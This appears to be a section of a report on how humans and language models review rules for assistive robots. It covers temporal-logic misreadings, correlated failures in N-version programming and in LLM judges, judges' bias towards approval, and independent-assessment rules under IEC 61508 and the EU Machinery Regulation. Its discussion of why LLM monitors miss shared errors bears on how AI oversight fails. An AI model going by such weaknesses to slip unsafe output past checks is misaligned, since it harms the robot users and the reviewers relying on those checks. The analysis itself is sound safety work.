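The drawings still show how a careful reviewer can go wrong. Participants who wrongly approved invalid rules were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than participants who correctly rejected them. They seem to have understood the rules well enough to find good routes, then treated those routes as proof that the rules were valid. One participant instead imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and asked whether the rules would stop it. This seems a good habit for anyone reviewing robot rules.

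### Misreading the rule itself

A reviewer has to know what a rule means before working out its consequences. A research group at Brown University began studying this after two members attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, surveyed 29 researchers who had used temporal logic, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers got 15% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English and 28% wrong when translating English into formulas. Students who had taken a course in the subject got 23 to 24% wrong when translating into English and 47% wrong when translating into formulas.

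The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For a robot, the difference could look like this:

```
G(person near → stop)      whenever a person is near, stop
person near → stop         if a person is near at the first step, stop
```

A robot that drives into somebody at the second step satisfies the second formula.

Many students and a few of the researchers also thought that an "until" formula could be true even if the second event never happened. Someone who believes this would wrongly conclude that a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies ¬collision U goal.

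Under another formula, whenever a red light is on, it must go off at the next step and come back on at the step after that. Eight people described this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues see this error as a kind of confirmation bias, and think people might have avoided it if the survey had also asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

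A sequel by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included people at a specialist symposium on temporal logic. It also tested how well people could judge whether one concrete sequence of events satisfies a formula. These are the error rates for three of the five groups:

| | Judging a concrete sequence | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
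|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium specialists | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| UK students, after lectures on the logic | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| US students, before any lecture on it | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The specialists made more errors than the UK students, which suggests that recent practice matters. But the specialists had less time and no refresher, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

### From a grid game to a therapist's desk

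An occupational therapist who reviews one of the Pittsburgh trees has an easier task in several ways. A tree with three yes-or-no questions has only four endings, all in plain English. It selects one setting for each situation, so the therapist doesn't have to search a range of permitted plans. The therapist also knows a lot about people with paralysis, while the participants at Lincoln Laboratory had just learned the rules of their game. The 45% figure is therefore not an estimate of how therapists would perform, and Siu and colleagues don't apply it to real robots either.

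But familiar words can mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world. A therapist who reads "medium speed" may assume a sensible speed, whatever value the robot's software assigns.

Combinations of trees are also harder to review than single trees. Three trees with four endings each have 12 endings to read, but up to 4³ = 64 combinations. A therapist who checked the 12 endings one at a time could approve them all and still miss a collision like the one with the cold water. To find it, the therapist would have to imagine a situation that isn't written down, which people found difficult in both Lincoln Laboratory experiments.

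The Pittsburgh therapists' mostly favourable ratings can't show how well they spot unsafe policies, because the researchers didn't plant any dangerous ones among the ten. If all ten were safe, a therapist who approved everything would look as good as one who could spot every hazard.

### Twenty-seven programmers and the same mistakes

Having a second language model review the rules costs less than having a therapist do it, and fatigue doesn't affect the model's reviews. But how useful those reviews are depends on whether the second model misses the same problems as the model that wrote the rules.

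Suppose the first model leaves a dangerous combination in 5% of its rule sets. If the second model misses a tenth of these, 0.5% of all rule sets are dangerous and go undetected. If it misses half because it overlooks the same dangers as the first model, the figure is 2.5%, five times as many.

Software engineers faced this problem with human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. The best-known test of that condition is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

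Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, when three points lie on a line, the angle between them can be 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these.

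Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes in a million cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

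Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in all three programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. This drop overstates the benefit a little, because more than half of all the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that most of a group shared, and the worst group of three still failed on 419 cases.

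*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the solutions came from one model, the gain was less than a third of what independent failures would have produced. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. The Pittsburgh team was therefore right to take its judge from another company, but this provides only some of the independence that a safety argument would need.

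Models' errors also overlap outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

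People's errors may differ from one another more than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the same holds for reviewing robot rules, a person might add more to a model's review than a second model would, even if the person were less accurate overall. This is a guess, because forecasting a political event and spotting a collision are very different tasks.

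### Models that approve too much

Language models can also be biased towards approval. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Suppose 5% of robot rule sets are unsafe, and a judge approves 96% of the safe ones and 75% of the unsafe ones. Of every 1,000 rule sets, the judge approves 912 safe ones and about 38 unsafe ones. About 4% of the approved rule sets are therefore unsafe, compared with 5% before review, so the judge's approval provides very little information.

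Asking the same model several times doesn't make its judgements reliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of copies of one model. With a small Qwen model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one judge to 48.2% with five, because the copies nearly always agreed.

Even a varied jury of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For a safety review, this suggests using the best available model and letting any reviewer's objection block the rules, instead of taking a majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* found that a veto by a minority of judges reduced the approval bias more than majority voting, although the veto was still limited because each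 judge caught few errors. A veto also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to check.

Newer models may well be much better reviewers than those tested in 2025. But none of these studies tested whether a model could find physical hazards in a robot's rules.

### What might help a reviewer

The strongest evidence supports giving reviewers concrete situations. All five groups in the sequel to the Brown study made fewer errors when judging one specific sequence of events than on any other task. Part of this advantage comes from the format, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Still, the specialists' error rate on this task was less than half their rate when describing formulas.

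A counterexample, such as the losing game of Pong, provides this kind of situation. The software searches all the cases in its model, and the reviewer only has to decide whether the one it found matters. This makes sense because people are bad at the search. But neither Lincoln Laboratory experiment tested whether reviewers do better when software finds the counterexamples.

Simulation can also help, particularly with facts that the rules leave out, such as braking distance. But the choice of runs matters, because three successful routes often persuaded people that bad rules were good, and three videos of a robot stopping in time might do the same. The 2024 team suggests automatically generating runs that only just satisfy the rules. For the assistive robot, that could mean showing the therapist the runs in which the robot comes closest to the user.

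There is less evidence for hazard checklists. SafeGate's 12-cell grid is one example, but Obi and colleagues tested it as part of an automated system, not as an aid for human reviewers. Siu and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, showing people several sets of rules and asking which one is valid, so that approval is no longer the easy answer.

Planting known hazards would be a practical way to compare all these aids. *CE-MRS* (2024) used a similar design to study how people find errors in the description of a team of robots. Participants worked through six scenarios, two with no errors and four with five each. The Pittsburgh team could similarly mix trees with swapped speeds, or pairs of trees that cause a collision, in with the real ones. The test would need to be fairly large, since a therapist who caught all of 30 planted hazards could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. Giving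 the same trees to a language model would also show whether it misses the same hazards as the therapists, and therefore how much safety a review by both would add.

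## What safety standards and European law ask of an independent assessor

The Pittsburgh team chose its own reviewers and decided what they would see. A company selling such a robot would have less freedom. International standards set out how independent of the designers an assessor should be and what evidence the assessor needs, and European law determines when the company must involve an outside assessor. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but following one is often the easiest way to show that a machine complies with the law.

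### How separate the assessor has to be

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly. Engineers who apply it identify each safety function, such as stopping before the robot touches somebody, and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

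Across a fleet of 10,000 care robots that each run for two hours a day, a function that only just meets SIL 1 will fail dangerously about once every five days. One that only just meets SIL 3 will do so about once every 500 days. A decision tree doesn't wear out as a relay does, so for software the level mainly determines how rigorously engineers have to specify, write and test it.

The level also determines who may assess the system. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the table from the standard's 2010 edition, which comes to this:

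| Highest SIL in the system | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | another person |
| 2 | another person or another department |
| 3 | another department or another organisation |
| 4 | another organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option is more suitable if the design is complex or new, or if the company hasn't built anything similar. A policy written by a language model would probably count as new. ABB, an engineering company, adds that the required independence depends on the possible consequences of a failure and the stage of the project. ABB describes IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, as less strict.

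According to extracts from the IEC's answers to common questions, published by Omron, "another organisation" can be an in-house team if its management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even when only an independent person is required.

A second language model used as a judge doesn't fit any row of the table. The researchers who built the Pittsburgh system also wrote the judge's instructions, so in the standard's terms it looks more like one of their own testing tools than an assessor.

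### What the assessor examines besides the code

The certification company Intertek (2026) says its assessors review how a client manages safety, how it works through the stages of a project, its safety requirements and their traceability, and its verification and validation. Traceability means an assessor can follow each hazard to a requirement, a design decision and a test result.

For the invented robot that hit its user while bringing cold water, the chain might look like this:

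| Document | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | the robot drives into a seated user while putting something down |
| Requirement | from every permitted speed, the robot stops at least 10 cm from the user |
| Design | an interlock starts braking at the stopping distance plus 10 cm |
| Test evidence | measured stopping distances with a full load, worn tyres and a late sensor reading |
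| Change record | new tyres fitted in March, stopping distances measured again |

An assessor given only the three trees could read every branch without learning whether the robot stops in time. With the whole chain, the assessor can also work backwards and ask why a requirement has no test, or why nobody listed a moving wheelchair as a hazard.

Yokogawa notes that the IEC standards call for an assessment before the hazards are introduced, which for a care robot means before it moves near its user. After that, IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the effects of each change and return to the earliest project stage that the change affects.

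A favourable assessment is evidence of safety but doesn't prove it. The airliner that ran off the runway at Warsaw, for example, had been certified. An industry group's guide to assessing software against the standard (The 61508 Association, 2023) includes a disclaimer that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which took part in the work, has not committed its inspectors to accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

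### Two standards for robots

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, the type closest to the one in Pittsburgh. According to ISO's summary, the standard has requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use. Safety engineers normally apply these in that order. The manufacturer of the invented robot would first consider removing the high speed, then add an interlock for the remaining danger, and only then put a warning in the manual, which would help a user with paralysis least.

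ISO's *Robotics* is due to replace the 2014 edition, and its final draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. The new edition extends the scope to service robots for personal and professional use and covers functional safety in more detail. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, it isn't intended for industrial or medical applications. The medical exclusion could matter here, since a robot sold to compensate for a disability may be a medical device.

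ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, who combines the robot with tools, fences, sensors and software for a particular job. The Robot Report says the 2025 edition absorbed a separate document on robots that work alongside people. The new edition applies those rules to "collaborative applications". An arm that is harmless while it carries a sponge may be dangerous when it carries a knife, so the arm's manufacturer can't complete the risk assessment alone.

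The same split could arise with a care robot, although ISO 10218 wouldn't apply to it. One company might build the robot, another supply the software that writes the trees, and a clinic set the robot up in somebody's kitchen. Hello Robot can measure how quickly its machine stops, but it can't know what standoff distance another company's software will set, so somebody has to take the integrator's role and assess the combination.

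### When a manufacturer may assess itself

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The regulation doesn't cover machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, or household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. A manufacturer might argue that a kitchen robot is such an appliance. If another EU law covers the same risk more specifically, that law applies instead, and this may include the law on medical devices.

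If the regulation applies, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, reduce them, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the file should describe the system's limitations and how the manufacturer tested the system. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance.

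Who carries out the assessment depends on a list in the regulation's first annex:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | most machines, including robots as such | the manufacturer |
| Part B | chainsaws, devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions | the manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
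| Part A | vehicle lifts, safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | always a notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. A notified body is an outside assessor approved by a member state. Neither the body nor its staff may have designed, made or sold the machine, and their pay must not depend on how many assessments they do or what they conclude. But the manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees, which could encourage leniency. To make shopping around harder, the law requires a manufacturer that applies for a design examination to declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another body.

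A company could legally put a care robot on the market without any outside review, unless part of it falls into a listed category. This is less strict than IEC 61508, which requires an independent person even at SIL 1.

The standards that would support self-assessment are also incomplete. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that a review of about 670 existing standards was nearly finished in April, and that participants worried about how little some of them covered AI.

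The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add further duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of the act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo".

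The criticism is partly justified, but the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products until 2 August 2028. Compared with leaving machinery where it was, the change creates a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that much depends on what the Commission writes, and that the existing safety requirements for machinery still apply in full.

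### Does the tree perform a safety function?

Suppose a language model has written a decision tree that sets a care robot's speed and its distance from the user. The tree doesn't change while the robot is running. Whether a notified body has to examine the tree depends first on whether it performs a safety function, which the Machinery Regulation defines as a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

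On one reading, the tree clearly performs a safety function, because keeping a robot away from somebody reduces the risk of a collision, and a wrong value could cause one. On the other reading, the tree sets a preference, like the seat position in a car, while the brakes and an interlock provide the protection.

Shankar and colleagues in effect use both arguments, since they present their checks on the trees as a guarantee of safety but rely on the robot's own limits to prevent physical harm. A manufacturer would have to choose one and support it in its risk assessment.

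The amended AI Act seems to favour the second reading. Under that act, a component performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a recital (an explanatory note in the law) excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. But a manufacturer couldn't avoid the rules just by calling the tree a comfort feature. The act also counts any component whose failure endangers people as a safety component, and the amendment left the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a safety function unchanged.

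A practical test, inferred here and not official, is to swap "low" and "high" throughout the tree and ask whether the robot could then hurt somebody. Without an interlock, the invented robot would hit its user, so the tree performs a safety function. With a proven interlock, the robot would be annoying but would still stop in time, so the interlock would perform the safety function.

### Is a frozen tree "self-evolving"?

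The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) describes two possible readings. Under the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment. Under the broad one, it also covers systems that adjusted their parameters during training and then stopped, which includes most machine learning in use today.

The regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Manufacturers have to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes most sense if the behaviour changes after sale. The broad reading fits one of the reasons for revising the old law. In an earlier document, the European Commission raised concerns about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product went on sale, a difficulty that exists even if the system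 does no further learning after sale.

On the narrow reading, a frozen tree is clearly not self-evolving. It probably isn't on the broad reading either, because nobody trained the tree itself. A language model wrote it, much as a programmer would, and an engineer can read every branch. The opposing argument is that the language model was trained, and faults from its training can end up in the tree.

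Under the broad reading, the tree written by the language model might not need a notified body, but a tree with exactly the same branches could need one if reinforcement learning had produced it. This is odd because both trees would make the robot behave identically.

The case changes if the product includes the software that writes the trees. Suppose the robot collects remarks from its user, sends them to a language model and installs a new tree overnight that nobody at the company has looked at. The robot's behaviour then evolves after sale with the help of machine learning, even though each tree stays fixed while it runs. A regulator could reasonably call that behaviour partially self-evolving even on the narrow reading.

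Putting the two questions together gives three likely outcomes, all of them inferences from the text:

| Design of the robot | Safety function? | Self-evolving? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interlock makes every permitted setting safe, and the tree chooses among them | probably not | makes no difference | the manufacturer |
| The tree provides the protection and stays the same after sale | yes | probably not | the manufacturer, unless the tree counts as a "logic unit" under Part B |
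| The tree provides the protection, and an automatic service replaces it after sale | yes | arguably | a notified body |

No court has interpreted these rules, since they don't apply yet, and official guidance is still incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November. Those chapters don't include the text on AI safety functions, because the drafting group hadn't fully agreed on it. The finished official guide won't be legally binding.

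### Does every new tree need a new assessment?

A "substantial modification" has the strictest consequences, because whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. It is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt from these duties.

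A new tree from the manufacturer's pipeline would rarely qualify, since the manufacturer planned for it. A clinic that replaced the pipeline with its own and allowed speeds the manufacturer had not considered might well legally become the manufacturer.

A different rule applies if a notified body has examined the design and issued a certificate, which lasts up to five years. The manufacturer must then report any change to the approved type that may affect its compliance, and the notified body must approve it. On a strict reading, the tree is part of the approved type, so every new tree that could affect safety needs approval. A more permissive reading treats the approved type as the robot with its full range of permitted settings, and a new tree only selects from that range.

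The regulation gives some support to the permissive reading. A manufacturer that produces machines in series and adapts each one to an individual user must provide specimens that represent the range of users. The notified body then examines the measures for adapting the machines rather than every adapted machine. This provision may have been written for physical fit, so applying it to decision trees is an inference, but the problem is similar.

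Another requirement limits that argument. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the control system must not allow the machine or its operators to change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A range of settings with even one dangerous combination therefore seems hard to defend, unless something else blocks that combination. In effect, the manufacturer needs the result proved earlier for a robot with safe limits, that every permitted setting leads from one safe state to another.

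The manufacturer can also ask a notified body to approve its quality system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and inspection. The notified body then audits the company regularly, may visit without warning, and has to evaluate changes to those procedures. This route seems better suited to a product whose rules change every week, because the assessor can examine how the company produces and checks its trees. The assessor would also have reason to ask what happens when the company switches to a newer language model.

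Even without a new assessment, if the trees count as safety software, the robot has to log every version installed after sale and keep each entry for five years after that version is installed. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find out which tree was running.

### One review per user, or one review of the range

The time needed to review every policy grows with the number of users. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, each gets two new policies a year, and a proper review takes four hours. The reviews would take 8,000 hours a year, or about five full-time assessors. If 1% of the policies are dangerous and the assessors miss a third of those, about seven dangerous policies reach users each year. People who review rules can easily make mistakes at that rate, and the work would be repetitive.

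The invented robot has only nine combinations of speed and standoff. An assessor could test each one in 20 situations, such as a wet floor or a wheelchair rolling forward, with ten runs of each. At five minutes per run, the 1,800 runs would take 150 hours. The company would need more time to prepare the hazard analysis and the environment model, but it wouldn't have to repeat the work for each user. These figures are illustrative, but the difference would be large even if the range review took ten times as long.

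A serious weakness of reviewing the range is that one mistake can affect everybody, whereas a mistake in an individual review is more likely to affect only one person. If the assessor underestimates the stopping distance on a wet floor, every user whose tree selects that combination is at risk. This justifies spending much more on the range review than on reviewing any single policy, and probably choosing an outside organisation even where the law would let the company assess itself.

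A range review also can't show whether a setting suits a particular person, so an occupational therapist still has to judge that. With the range already approved, the therapist could concentrate on the user's needs without guessing how quickly the robot stops.

The assessor would need to repeat the range review when something it depends on changes, such as the brakes, the distance sensor, the robot's weight or the list of permitted values. A new language model wouldn't affect the collision result, but a new user might, if her wheelchair moves faster than the assessor assumed or her feet extend beyond the point from which the robot measures its distance. Whoever delivers the robot should check those assumptions in her home before switching it on.
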